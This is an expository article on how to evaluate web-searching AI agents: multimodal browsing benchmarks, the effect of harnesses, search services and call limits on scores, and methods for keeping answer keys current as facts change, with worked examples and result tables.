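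Running the agent with the picture but no search (the first column) measures how much it can answer from sight and memory. No model got above 6.4% on these tasks this way. On the 34 tasks that require telling look-alike objects apart, all 16 models scored zero without search and the best agents reached 44% with it, so search was clearly necessary. VisBrowse-Bench looks weaker by this measure. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 32.5% with the picture alone, 37.9% with text search, and 39.1% with both text search and image tools. Zhang and colleagues required every question to involve at least two pieces of visual evidence, yet image tools added only 1.2 points. Either many of the questions can be answered without the later pictures, or the agent used the image tools badly.

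### Where scores stand in late 2026

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result on VisBrowse-Bench, answering 47.6% of its 169 questions correctly. In November, the best agent on VisSearch-Bench, built on Kimi K3, solved 26.5%, and GPT-5.5 solved 25.5%. Neither test included the newest models, so current agents may do better.

The lower figure doesn't mean that agents have become worse at interpreting images since March, because VisSearch-Bench's score counts only complete answers and a third of its tasks involve checking every member of a set. On those tasks, GPT-5.5 earned 44% of the available partial credit but completed only 9%.

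The limits on a run account for some of the failures. One task is to identify which of 30 architectural drawings show a complete exterior wall, which the catalogue titles don't reveal. The harness allows 20 images per task, so an agent that opened the drawings one at a time would reach the limit before seeing them all, even if it read each one correctly. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash first received image files it couldn't view, later hit the image limit, and ended up classifying two drawings and reporting that it couldn't verify the other 28.

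In another failure, the agent had the information it needed. The task shows part of an old map and asks for the modern name of a canyon on it. GPT-5.5 found a map of Washington State whose text mentioned the same old name and a gravel pit, and accepted it without comparing the two pictures. A later search result listed a canyon in Arizona, but the agent kept looking in Washington. The mistake began with the skipped picture comparison, but a final-answer score can't distinguish it from a failed search.

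### A worked example: the price board

Suppose a writer photographs a handwritten price board in a Prague café and never posts the picture. Soup costs 75 Kč, salad 95 Kč and coffee 65 Kč. The question is:

"We had two soups and a coffee here. What did that cost in euros, at the European Central Bank's reference rate for 29 December 2023? Round to the nearest cent."

The text contains no price and doesn't mention the currency. The reference steps are:

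1. Read the two prices and recognise Kč as Czech crowns.
2. Find the rate, which was 24.724 crowns to the euro.
3. Add 75, 75 and 65 to get 215 crowns, and divide by 24.724 to get €8.70.

An agent that reads the 7 in 75 as a 1 answers €3.84, and one that takes the soup's price from the salad line answers €10.31. Mistaking the crowns for Swedish ones is more confusing, because the wrong exchange rate in the trace looks like a search failure. The agent searches competently for the wrong currency, finds a rate of 11.096 crowns to the euro and answers €19.38. Another agent might read the board correctly but use the rate from the end of 2024, 25.185, and answer €8.54.

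Four runs separate these two agents:

| Run | Agent that misread the currency | Agent that found the wrong rate |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and all tools | €19.38 | €8.54 |
| Typed copy of the board and all tools | €8.70 | €8.54 |
| Picture but no search, asked only for the bill in local money | 215 Swedish crowns | 215 Czech crowns |
| No picture, all tools | No answer | No answer |

The typed copy, which should spell out "Czech crowns", corrects the first agent's answer but doesn't change the second's. The run without search confirms the cause, because the bill in local money depends only on the picture and a simple sum. If either agent answered €8.70 without the picture, the writer would know the question leaks. A person has to type the copy, because if the agent's own model did it, a 7 misread as a 1 would carry over into the text, and the first two runs would both give €3.84.

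The same comparison works for a whole set. Imagine that an agent answers 60 of 100 such questions correctly with the pictures and 82 with typed copies:

| | Right with typed copy | Wrong with typed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Right with picture | 57 | 3 |
| Wrong with picture | 25 | 15 |

Misreading the picture probably explains most of the 25 questions that the agent got right only with the typed copy. It can't explain the 3 that the agent got right only with the picture, so ordinary variation between runs probably accounts for a few of the 25 as well. In the 15 that it got wrong both ways, the search or the arithmetic failed, but the agent may have misread the picture too. Asking it for the bill in local currency on those 15 would show how often it did.

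## Choosing the search engine, the harness and the limits on a run

The people who build a test write the questions and also choose the harness, the search service, the page reader (the program that turns a web page into text for the model) and the limits on each run, such as the cap of 20 images in VisSearch-Bench. A model's score depends on all of these choices as well as on the model itself.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a Princeton project, runs some models in more than one harness. Its GAIA page, *GAIA Benchmark*, covers the 165 public questions. The two harnesses are the leaderboard's own general-purpose agent and Open Deep Research, a research agent from Hugging Face. The dollar figures below are the cost of running all the questions once.

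| Model | General-purpose agent | Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning effort | 64.2% ($122) | 35.8% ($114) |
| o4-mini, low reasoning effort | 58.2% ($73) | 47.9% ($81) |
| o4-mini, high reasoning effort | 54.5% ($59) | 55.8% ($185) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.4% ($5) | 28.5% ($13) |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 106 questions correctly in one harness and 59 in the other. It beat o4-mini at low effort by 6 points in the first harness and lost to it by 12 in the second, so the ranking of the two models depends on the harness. At high effort, o4-mini scored about the same in both harnesses but cost three times as much in one. Each figure comes from a single run, but chance can't plausibly explain the 47-question gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two scores.

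### What a change of harness does

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five newer models through three harnesses on 139 GAIA questions from Levels 1 and 2, with three planned attempts at each. The first harness was the simple loop of thought, action and observation. The second used the same model as planner, tool user and progress reviewer, in three separate roles. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without any tools and then carried it out from a fresh prompt.

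Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between harnesses. On Level 2 it scored 56% with the simple loop and 84% with the three roles, while GPT-5.5's best and worst harnesses were only 6 points apart on the same questions. But the simple loop also had different tools, including a browser where the others had a search tool, so the 28-point gap reflects both the loop and the tools. The three-role and plan-first harnesses had identical tools, so comparing them is a cleaner measure of the effect of structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.2% on Level 2 with the three roles and 86.0% with the plan written first. GPT-5.5 gained less than a point from the same switch on Level 1.

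The 28-point gap also depends on how crashes are counted. Anthropic's service returned an error code that the harness's software couldn't read, which ended many runs, mostly in the two more structured harnesses. Starace calculated the 28-point gap without those runs. Counting them as wrong answers cuts it to 14 points. Neither choice is quite fair, because leaving the runs out may remove the questions that needed the most page reading, and counting them as wrong penalizes the agent for a software fault.

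Evidence from coding is mixed on how much the harness affects results. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.5's score on the same benchmark rose from 45.9% to 55.4% after a change of harness. But in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks, the harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in results. It mainly affected token use, with Kimi K3 using twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another. Harness effects are probably larger in tests of search, because a coding agent with a command line can make up for most missing tools, but a search agent can't make up for a search tool that never returns the right page.

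Adding questions doesn't solve the problem. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, split the variation in the Princeton leaderboard's results by source. They express the reliability of a ranking of models, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a formula that amounts to this:

reliability = M / (M + Q/q + H/h + R/(q × h))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models. Q is the variance from some models doing better on particular questions, H is the variance from some doing better with particular harnesses, and R is the remaining variance. The numbers of questions and harnesses are q and h. Adding questions shrinks only the terms that contain q. If M and H are equal, the reliability of a test with one harness can't exceed 0.5, however many questions it has. A second harness raises that limit to 0.67.

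Across the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of model-and-harness pairs, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of models alone. Readers can therefore put some trust in a ranking of pairs when choosing an agent, but they should run two models in at least two harnesses before claiming that one is better.

Small details of the harness can affect scores too. In AssistantBench, a set of web tasks, agents were supposed to return nothing if they couldn't find the answer. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that its harness gave a conflicting instruction, to return an answer and set a separate field to false. Some models then returned an explanation of why they were abstaining, which counted as an answer and lowered their scores. The paper also reports that some companies replace the model behind a name without notice, so two runs under the same model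 name may use different models.

### The live web or a fixed collection

A live search service gives the agent the same web that its users have, including pages published that day. But the results change without warning, so a tester who reruns an agent a month later can't tell whether a different score comes from the agent or from the search results.

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. They started from the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp, which come with answers but no sources. They gave each question and its answer to o3, an OpenAI model, and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. It failed on 124 questions, and for another 137 the team couldn't download at least one of the pages. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the rest and looking for missing evidence, which left 830 questions.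 To make the search difficult, the team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, then added the pages Google returned for them to the collection.

Because every agent searches the same documents, a tester can change one part of the set-up and keep the rest the same. Chen and colleagues changed the search method, using either BM25 or Qwen3-Embedding-8B. BM25, an older method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B turns texts into lists of numbers, which are used to find documents similar in meaning to the query. With both methods, each search gave the agent the first 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) of five documents. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

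| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 |

Better search helped every model, but by different amounts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 with BM25, but lower than both with the newer search method.

The page reader also helped, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6% by letting it open whole documents. When given all the evidence, the model answered 93.5% of questions correctly, so most of its failures came from not finding the evidence. Reasoning effort had an even larger effect on gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, whose accuracy rose from 24.9% on low effort to 42.9% on high. Its average number of searches rose from 2 to 18. But in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, more reasoning effort brought no gain in 21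 of 36 comparisons.

A fixed collection leaves out some of what makes the web hard to search. An agent never meets a page that blocks it or has to choose between an old figure and one published yesterday. The selection also removed about a third of the original questions, mostly because o3, the download software or the students had trouble with the evidence. The collection also contains an unusually high share of evidence. Each question has about six evidence documents, so roughly one document in twenty is evidence for some question in the test.

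Chen and colleagues checked whether the size of the document collection mattered by adding more than nine million other documents. They concluded that it didn't, because the newer of the two search methods still beat BM25. But with Qwen3-32B, its lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7, and they tested only two models, both weak. Researchers have since moved to larger collections. *CORE* (2026) runs the same questions against 553 million documents from a collection built independently of the benchmark.

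A fixed collection is the better choice for comparing models or search methods. Finding out how an agent will perform for its users requires the live web, which makes the search service one of the settings. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) changed only the search service on a sample of 100 questions from *K-BrowseComp*, a set of questions about Korea. When Exa replaced Perplexity, Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 29% to 17%, while K-EXAONE's rose from 12% to 15%. The rise of three questions could easily be chance, but the fall of twelve probably reflects the service.

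### One agent, three search services

Agents using different search services can also reach the same score in different ways. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) asked a GPT-5.4 agent the same 100 questions using Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl separately. The questions came from the hard part of SealQA, a set of questions for which web searches tend to return conflicting or unhelpful results. The model, prompt and page reader stayed the same. Each search returned up to ten results, each with a title, address and snippet. The agent could then answer, search again or open a page, for up to ten rounds.

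A second model, Kimi K2.6, labeled each result by whether it contained enough information to give the reference answer. One of the researchers checked 180 of its labels and agreed with 164 of the 174 that were clear.

| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Questions with support visible before opening a page | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Questions with support only after opening a page | 3 | 8 | 3 |
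| Questions on which the agent tried to open a page | 65 | 76 | 81 |
| Median search-result text per question, in tokens | 7,810 | 5,911 | 2,704 |

Brave's results contained support for nearly twice as many questions as the others' did, but they also contained the most text. Firecrawl did better than Brave relative to the amount of text. The experiment can't separate the effect of the quality of Brave's results from the effect of their length.

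Selvam and Ghosh then sorted the questions by whether the search results showed support and whether the agent tried to open a page. When the results showed support, an attempt counted only if it was to open a page whose result had shown that support. For each group, the table gives the number of correct answers out of the total number of questions.

| Support visible in the results? | Page opened? | Their label | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
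|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, a supporting one | Smart | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Yes | No supporting one | Missed | 11 of 27 | 7 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| No | Yes | Blind | 11 of 54 | 16 of 67 | 18 of 72 |
| No | No | No-op | 0 of 16 | 1 of 17 | 0 of 12 |

The label "missed" is a little unfair, because a good snippet can make opening the page unnecessary. With Brave, the agent answered 11 of those 27 questions correctly. But snippets can also mislead. When asked how many times Blake Shelton won *The Voice* as a coach between 2015 and 2023, the agent answered nine without opening any pages. One Brave snippet listed the five winning seasons in that period, but others gave Shelton's lifetime total of nine.

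The two tables together imply that many correct answers had no recorded support. With Firecrawl, the agent correctly answered 18 questions that had no support in the search results, and opening pages turned up support on only 3 questions, so at least 15 correct answers had no recorded support. The same subtraction gives at least 8 for Brave and 9 for Tavily, for a total of at least 32 of the 76 correct answers. Kimi K2.6 judged one document at a time, so it may have overlooked evidence spread across several. The agent may also have remembered or guessed some answers.

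The agent answered only 10 questions correctly with all three services, 12 with exactly two and 22 with just one, for a total of 44. An agent that always used the right service would therefore have scored 44 instead of 26, but Selvam and Ghosh could identify the right service only in hindsight. They also ran the agent just once with each service. Three runs with a single service would probably also have produced correct answers to more questions in total than any one run, so ordinary variation may explain part of the gain.

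The near-identical scores also do not show that the services are equally good. The 95% interval for the difference between Brave and Tavily runs from nine fewer correct answers to nine more. Another agent might write different queries or open more pages, which could favour a different service. The services were also tested one after another on a single morning, 17 May 2026, so a change on the web or a temporary slowdown in the page reader could have affected only one of them. Sending each question to all three services before moving to the next would have reduced that risk at no extra cost.

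### How many steps to allow

A low limit ends runs that might have succeeded. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) shows this with an agent that searches a database of linked facts instead of the web. With a limit of 10 tool calls, the agent ran out on 118 of 258 questions before answering. With a limit of 30, it ran out on 11, and raising the limit further did not measurably improve accuracy.

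For web search, a higher limit can do surprisingly little, because agents often stop early. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp with separate, equal limits on searches and on page visits:

| Limit per tool | Correct | Average searches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 |
| 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 |
| 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 |

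The agent used only about 14 of the 100 searches it was allowed. Liu and colleagues then showed it a running count of the calls it had used and had left, along with brief advice on using them. It now scored 12.8% with a limit of 10, about the same as it had with a limit of 100 and no count. The count raised its score with a limit of 100 to 14.6%. These gains are small, but they are a reason to report whether the agent knew its limit.

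Lee and colleagues allowed ten searches per question. GPT-5.5 averaged 7.1 searches on the questions it got right and 9.2 on those it got wrong, so many of its failures must have ended at or near the limit. Doubling the limit changed Gemma-4-31B's score from 29% to 28% and K-EXAONE's from 12% to 16%, but the team didn't try this with GPT-5.5. They contrast GPT-5.5's 45.7% on their questions with a reported 84.4% on BrowseComp, but the ten-search limit may account for part of that difference.

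Limits can also change which agent comes first. In *DeepStress* (2026), rankings by correctness became reasonably stable only after about 50 tool calls. Suppose a tester gives 100 questions to a slow, thorough agent and a fast one:

| | Right | Wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow agent, limit of 10 calls | 48 | 12 | 40 |
| Fast agent, limit of 10 calls | 55 | 41 | 4 |
| Slow agent, limit of 40 calls | 71 | 24 | 5 |
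| Fast agent, limit of 40 calls | 57 | 42 | 1 |

With the lower limit, the fast agent leads by seven, but the unfinished runs could have reversed the order. If they had all succeeded, the slow agent would have reached 88 and the fast agent 59. With the higher limit, the slow agent leads by 14, and the fast agent's one unfinished run can't change the order.

To choose a limit on calls, a tester can run a small sample with a high limit and count the calls in the successful runs. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro needed more than 50 calls on only 0.8% of BrowseComp questions. If the budget requires a lower limit, the tester should report the number of unfinished runs next to the score.

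### Settings to report

A report of results should state:

- the model's exact version, the company that served it, its reasoning effort and its temperature
- the harness and its version, with the full prompt and the tool descriptions
- for the live web, the search service, its country and language settings, the number and length of results, and the dates of the runs
- for a fixed collection, its name and version and the search method
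- the page reader, any cap on page length, and how many pages failed to load
- the type of calculator
- the limits on tool calls, time and cost, whether the agent knew them, and how many runs reached them
- the treatment of crashes and retries
- any sites that the harness blocked, such as those with leaked answers
- the number of runs per question and the total cost

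## Keeping the answer key correct when facts change

Repeating a run with the same settings can still produce a different score, because the facts behind the questions may have changed. SelfAware, a question set from 2023, lists China as the world's most populous country. An agent that finds the current answer, India, gets no credit.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked five widely used question sets for outdated reference answers. They picked out the questions whose answers can change and searched the web for the answers as of July 2025. The answers they found differed from the reference answers on 24% to 64% of these questions across the five sets. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving a current answer on 17% to 24% of the questions, depending on the set.

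Some of these differences are probably search errors. When people checked a sample of the retrieved answers, they found about one in ten wrong. The 64% is especially doubtful because it comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where even random answers would disagree with the key only about half the time. But even a much lower rate would distort a comparison, because agents that search well lose marks under a stale key and agents that repeat outdated facts gain them.

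A fixed collection of web pages, like the one in BrowseComp-Plus, avoids the problem as long as the key and the pages date from the same time. On the live web, a tester has to either avoid questions whose answers change or update the key when they do.

### Settled facts and fixed dates

The simplest option is to ask only about past events, such as how long a 1966 spaceflight lasted, so that the answer key needs almost no maintenance. But such a test can't measure whether an agent finds the latest figure, which is often the reason for giving it a search tool.

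Settled facts are also easier for models to recall without searching. *FinSearchComp* (Hu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) contains 635 questions about financial data, 244 on current values and 391 on past ones. On the global half of the set, models without search got none of the current values right, but the best of them correctly answered 23.5% of the simple historical questions.

Even past figures can change, because statistics agencies revise them. Hu and colleagues dealt with this by accepting a range of answers or stating the reference date in the question.

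Adding a date to the question is the next easiest option. The answer to "What is the VIX at?" changes daily, but asking "What was the closing value of the VIX on April 25, 2022?" fixes it permanently. The only extra work for the writer is finding a source for that date. Dating works well for share prices and exchange rates, which have public archives. It works less well for a company's staff numbers or the price of a museum ticket, because the organisation usually overwrites the old figure on its website, making the question harder every year regardless of the agent's ability.

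### People who recheck the answers

A tester who wants undated questions can pay people to keep the answers current. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) did this in *FreshLLMs* with FreshQA, a set of 600 questions in four groups. Answers in the first group almost never change, those in the second change over several years, and those in the third change within a year. Questions in the fourth group have a false premise, such as which round Novak Djokovic lost in at the 2022 Australian Open, where he wasn't allowed to play.

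For each question, the writer recorded a web page that supports the answer and the year the answer last changed. The team added a date for the next review and left out any question whose answer was likely to change more than once a week. A question can also move between categories. For example, "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023, but it would become an ordinary question if Musk married again.

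Writing the questions cost little, at $2 each for the freelancers, but reviewing them costs more because it has to continue. In October 2024 the team was promising updates "weekly or upon request" on the project's GitHub page, FreshLLMs, and asking users to report any changes it had missed. A later copy of the page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists a version from 6 May 2025 and gives 13 May as the date of the next.

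Other researchers' copies of the questions, however, stay the same unless someone updates them. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) reused 49 fast-changing FreshQA questions and 95 questions from two other sets. The researchers kept the original reference answers, including some they later found to be wrong, and examined those errors separately. Keeping the original answers makes results easier to compare with earlier work but leaves known errors in the key. Vu and colleagues advise using the latest version of FreshQA as soon as possible after its release.

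An out-of-date agent can still give an answer that matches a current key. When Vu and colleagues were writing, *Succession* was the most recent winner of the Emmy for outstanding drama series. It had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could have given the right answer without knowing about the later award.

### New questions on a schedule

A tester can replace old questions with new ones instead of updating their answers. RealTime QA takes about 30 questions a week from news quizzes, according to *OKBench* (2025). This requires little writing, but it limits the test to topics the quizzes cover.

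*LiveSearchBench* (2025) makes its questions from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as short statements, such as which club a player belongs to. A program compares two copies of the database from different dates and turns the new or changed statements into questions. It keeps a question only if a database query returns exactly one answer. Five PhD researchers reviewed the 300 questions made from changes in late 2021 and the 300 made from changes in mid-2025.

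With the best search method tried, Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered about 62% of the 2021 questions and 30% of the 2025 ones. The researchers attribute most of the drop to the newness of the facts but concede that the 2025 questions may also happen to be harder. The main drawback of replacing questions is that when the score changes, nobody can tell how much of the change comes from the agent and how much from the new questions.

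The database check shows only that Wikidata contains one answer, and there may be a second correct answer that Wikidata lacks. Editors may also add a statement decades after the event it describes, so a batch of "new" facts can include old ones that a model can recall without searching.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted harder questions for *EvoBrowseComp*, so they had DeepSeek-V3.2 agents search the web for facts from 2026 and combine them into 800 questions that take at least five steps. This used about 40,000 GPU hours, or about 50 per question. They call the automatic method cheap to repeat, but also give its high cost as a reason to update the set only once a year.

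People checked 400 of the questions against the evidence the agents had collected, and 87.8% passed every check. The rest had some fault, such as wrong evidence or ambiguous wording. The yearly update removes questions that most models can answer without tools and adds new ones, but it has no step for rechecking the answers to the questions that remain. If one of those answers has changed, models are less likely to match the old key, so the question is more likely to stay in the set.

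### Scripts for the answers that move

Hu and colleagues kept the same questions and automated only the answers that change. For each of the 244 questions about current values, experts wrote code that requests the value from a data service. The other 391 questions have stored answers. The whole set took experts about 240 hours, or 23 minutes per question. Someone still has to repair the code whenever a service changes its format or closes.

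A script also has to run at the right time. If an agent looks up a share price at 11:00 and the script fetches it at 11:20, the two prices can differ even though both are correct. Hu and colleagues therefore ran these questions after the markets had closed. They accepted any value between the day's high and low for some stock indices, and allowed a margin beyond that range for exchange rates.

That range is wide enough for some outdated answers to pass. In an example with made-up figures from the judge's instructions, the dollar trades between 7.1855 and 7.1934 yuan after closing at 7.1900 the day before. An agent that reported the previous day's close would pass, especially since the instructions tell the judge to ignore dates.

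### LiveSearch: a program for every answer

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LiveSearch*, extended this approach to a whole set of financial questions. Suppose the question is about the latest closing price of Beijing Automotive, a company listed in Hong Kong. LiveSearch handles it as follows:

1. **Frozen question text.** A language model words the question once, and the wording never changes. It can refer to time only in relative terms, such as "the most recent trading day". A filter rejects any text with a calendar date.
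2. **Program.** A short program sends a request to a commercial financial data service and takes one value from the response, here the closing price in the newest row. The program contains no branches, so the same response always produces the same answer. The model that words the question can't change which value the program takes.
3. **Matching rule.** Each question has one of three rules. "Exact" rounds the agent's number to the precision of the reference answer. "Approx" compares the two numbers at the coarser of their precisions, but to at least two decimal places, and also accepts a small relative error. "Semantic" accepts any answer with the same meaning. A number with the wrong sign fails under every rule.
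4. **Daily snapshot.** Each day, a job changes the dates in the requests, reruns the programs and saves the answers in a dated file that nobody edits afterwards. The file also records the unrounded value, the date it belongs to and the request that produced it. The marker always uses the file for the day of the run.
5. **Failure rule.** If the file has no answer for one of the day's questions, or has an error in its place, the whole evaluation fails. It never falls back on an older value.

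The failure rule is strict, but LiveSearch leaves out a question before the agents see it if the service has no data for it that day, for example because nobody traded the share in large blocks. On a typical day, about 110 of the 153 questions in the pool remained. Two scores from different days may therefore cover different questions, so a fair comparison has to use only the questions common to both days.

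Six models searched the ordinary web for the answers, without access to the data service.

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.2% |
| Step 5 Preview | 74.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.9% |

On a set of about 110 questions, the gap between first and last place would be six or seven questions, too few for a reliable ranking.

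### How fast the answers went out of date

Wang and colleagues compared the LiveSearch snapshots for 14, 15 and 16 September 2026, using the 109 questions that had answers on all three days. The reference answer changed at least once for 76 of them, or 70%. This figure depends heavily on the choice of questions, because market prices and valuations accounted for 71 of the 76 changes, while interest rates hardly moved.

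The team then submitted old reference answers as if an agent had given them. The previous day's answers failed on 66 of the 109 questions on the second day and on 68 on the third. The first day's answers failed on 71 on the third day. An agent that had memorised the key would therefore have scored about 39% a day later, and a tester who forgot to update the key for one day would have marked roughly 60% of correct answers wrong.

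Old answers can also become right again. Four of the answers from 14 September failed on the 15th and passed on the 16th. One was the daily change in a share price, which rounded to −0.01 Hong Kong dollars on the 14th, 0.01 on the 15th and −0.01 on the 16th. As with *Succession*, an out-of-date answer matched the current one by luck.

An answer can stay the same even when the daily job works. Of the 33 answers that didn't change, 17 had newer data that rounded to the same value, and 16 had no newer data. One bank deposit rate stayed at 1.30% on all three days because the latest figure dated from January. LiveSearch saves each value with its date, so the two cases can be distinguished.

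### What a stable average can hide

The wording of a LiveSearch question never changes, so a tester can track the same question from day to day. Wang and colleagues did this with three models on 85 questions, comparing a run on 14 September with one on 16 September. They graded each run against that day's answer key.

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on 14 September | 57 | 60 | 59 |
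| Correct on 16 September | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Went from right to wrong | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| Went from wrong to right | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| Correct on both days | 46 | 49 | 47 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's average stayed the same, but its result changed on 22 questions. Someone who relied on the agent for one particular figure each day would have found it much less consistent than its average.

All the net losses came from the 29 questions whose reference answer was the same on both dates, so the results don't support blaming the changed answers. Each model started with 21 of these questions correct. DeepSeek V4 Pro ended with 15, GLM-5.3 with 16 and Kimi K3 with 18, and no model correctly answered one it had missed on the first date. On the 56 questions whose reference answer changed, DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 36 correct to 42, GLM-5.3 rose from 38 to 41, and Kimi K3 stayed at 39.

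These were single runs, so chance may explain some of the losses. But 14 losses and no gains suggest a shared cause, perhaps a change in the web pages or a fault in the page reader, which had been out of service on 15 September. Without the dated keys, a tester might have blamed these losses on stale answers.

### When the data service and public pages disagree

LiveSearch takes its answers from a commercial service, but the agents see only public pages. If the two disagree, an agent can lose a mark for correctly reporting what a reputable website says.

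Some agents gave the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds as 1.247%, which they got from a website that collects market data. The official figure, which the service also used, was 1.2439%. The answer key is defensible here because an official figure exists and other agents found it, but few users would care about a difference of 0.003 percentage points.

Adjusted share prices are a harder case because data providers recalculate prices for dividends and share splits in different ways. Hu and colleagues asked only about unadjusted prices because they found such large differences between databases. They took similar care with the market value of companies listed on two exchanges, and they note that the price of a cryptocurrency depends on the exchange. LiveSearch does ask about adjusted prices, and its team counts an answer based on another method as the agent's failure to match the definition.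 That is fair if the question states the method. Otherwise, two careful people using different providers would get different answers, and only one would match the key.

The way LiveSearch selects questions may make this worse. In a pilot, 41 of the 86 questions were solved by all 11 models and 10 by none. When choosing the final pool, the team dropped the types of question that every model in a preliminary run had answered correctly, but it describes no similar check on questions that no model could answer. Questions with disputed definitions are likely to be more common among those. Even the best model missed a quarter of the marks, and an unknown part of that quarter may therefore be due to disagreement between sources.

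Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because the data service is proprietary, so they can read the saved answers but can't rerun the programs. It would be useful to give the agents the data service as a tool, an experiment the team leaves for later. If scores then rose to nearly 100%, the errors agents make without it would come from the web search or from differences between sources. A person could separate these two causes by looking up the missed answers on public pages.

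A tester with a smaller set can do that check in advance. Suppose a person looks up 100 of the programs' answers on public pages on the same day, without seeing the key, and gets a different value for six of them. If the pages do give different values from the service, an agent that makes no mistakes could still score as low as 94%. The tester can fix those questions by naming the source and method in them, or delete them.

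### Does the agent look when nobody tells it to?

Many real requests don't include words like "latest" or "current" to warn an agent that a fact may have changed. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) gives the example of a request for a Normandy itinerary. Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested the Bayeux Tapestry Museum, which is closed until October 2027. When asked directly about the museum, the same model found that it was closed.

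To measure this difference, the team used Wikidata to find deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, and wrote a direct and an indirect question about each. For example, Anne Hidalgo left office as mayor of Paris on 28 March 2026. The direct question was whether she was currently the mayor of Paris. The indirect question was which leaders of major European capitals should sign a pledge on behalf of their cities. An agent failed the indirect question if it recommended Hidalgo.

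An agent that doesn't know about the change might still leave Hidalgo out by chance. The team therefore ran each model three times without search and kept an indirect question only if the model recommended the person all three times. The table shows results for four of the eight models on the questions about deaths, using each company's own search tool. Each cell gives the percentage correct on direct questions, then on indirect ones.

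| Model | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.0 / 58.5 | 96.5 / 69.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0 / 57.5 | 100.0 / 92.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5 / 54.0 | 100.0 / 87.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.0 / 58.5 | 98.5 / 64.5 |

The gap was smaller for departures from office than for deaths, with medians of 15 and 27.5 points at high effort. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check officeholders more readily because offices change hands routinely.

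Most of the failures occurred without a relevant search, so misleading search results don't explain them. The team also ran all eight models in a common harness that recorded their searches. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort level, at least 75% of the failures on questions about deaths came from runs with no search or only unrelated ones. The harness's prompt told the models to search before answering questions that might depend on the date, but at high effort, Claude Opus 4.7 made no search on 23% of these questions. When it searched at least twice, it got 78% right, close to the other models.

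These results mean that a high score on questions about the "latest" value is weak evidence that an agent will notice a change by itself. The percentages don't estimate how often agents recommend dead people in ordinary use, because the team selected questions on which each model's memory would mislead it. Newer models may also check more often.

The answer key for such a test is unusually easy to maintain because a death never needs rechecking. But the questions stop testing search once a new model has learned of the death in training. The model can then leave the person out without searching, so the tester needs a more recent event.

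### A worked example: the mayor of Paris

Suppose that on 5 December 2025 a writer asks:

"How many full months is it since the current mayor of Paris first took office?"

Hidalgo took office on 5 April 2014, so the answer is 140. A year later, the correct answer is 8, because her successor took over at the end of March 2026. An agent that still assumes Hidalgo is mayor would answer 152.

The writer could prepare for this in three ways:

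- **Dated.** "On 5 December 2025, how many full months was it since the mayor of Paris had first taken office?" The writer stores 140 and never has to change it.
- **Rechecked.** The wording stays as it was, and a person looks up the mayor and recalculates the answer at each review.
- **Computed.** The wording stays as it was. On the day of the test, a program asks Wikidata who holds the office, reads the date on which that person first took it, and counts the full months since then.

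| Version | Key on 5 December 2026 | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original, never updated | 140 | The count from a year ago |
| Dated | 140 | The correct count for 2025 |
| Rechecked on 1 December | 8 | The correct current count |
| Last rechecked on 1 November | 7 | The count from a month ago |
| Computed from an up-to-date entry | 8 | The correct current count |
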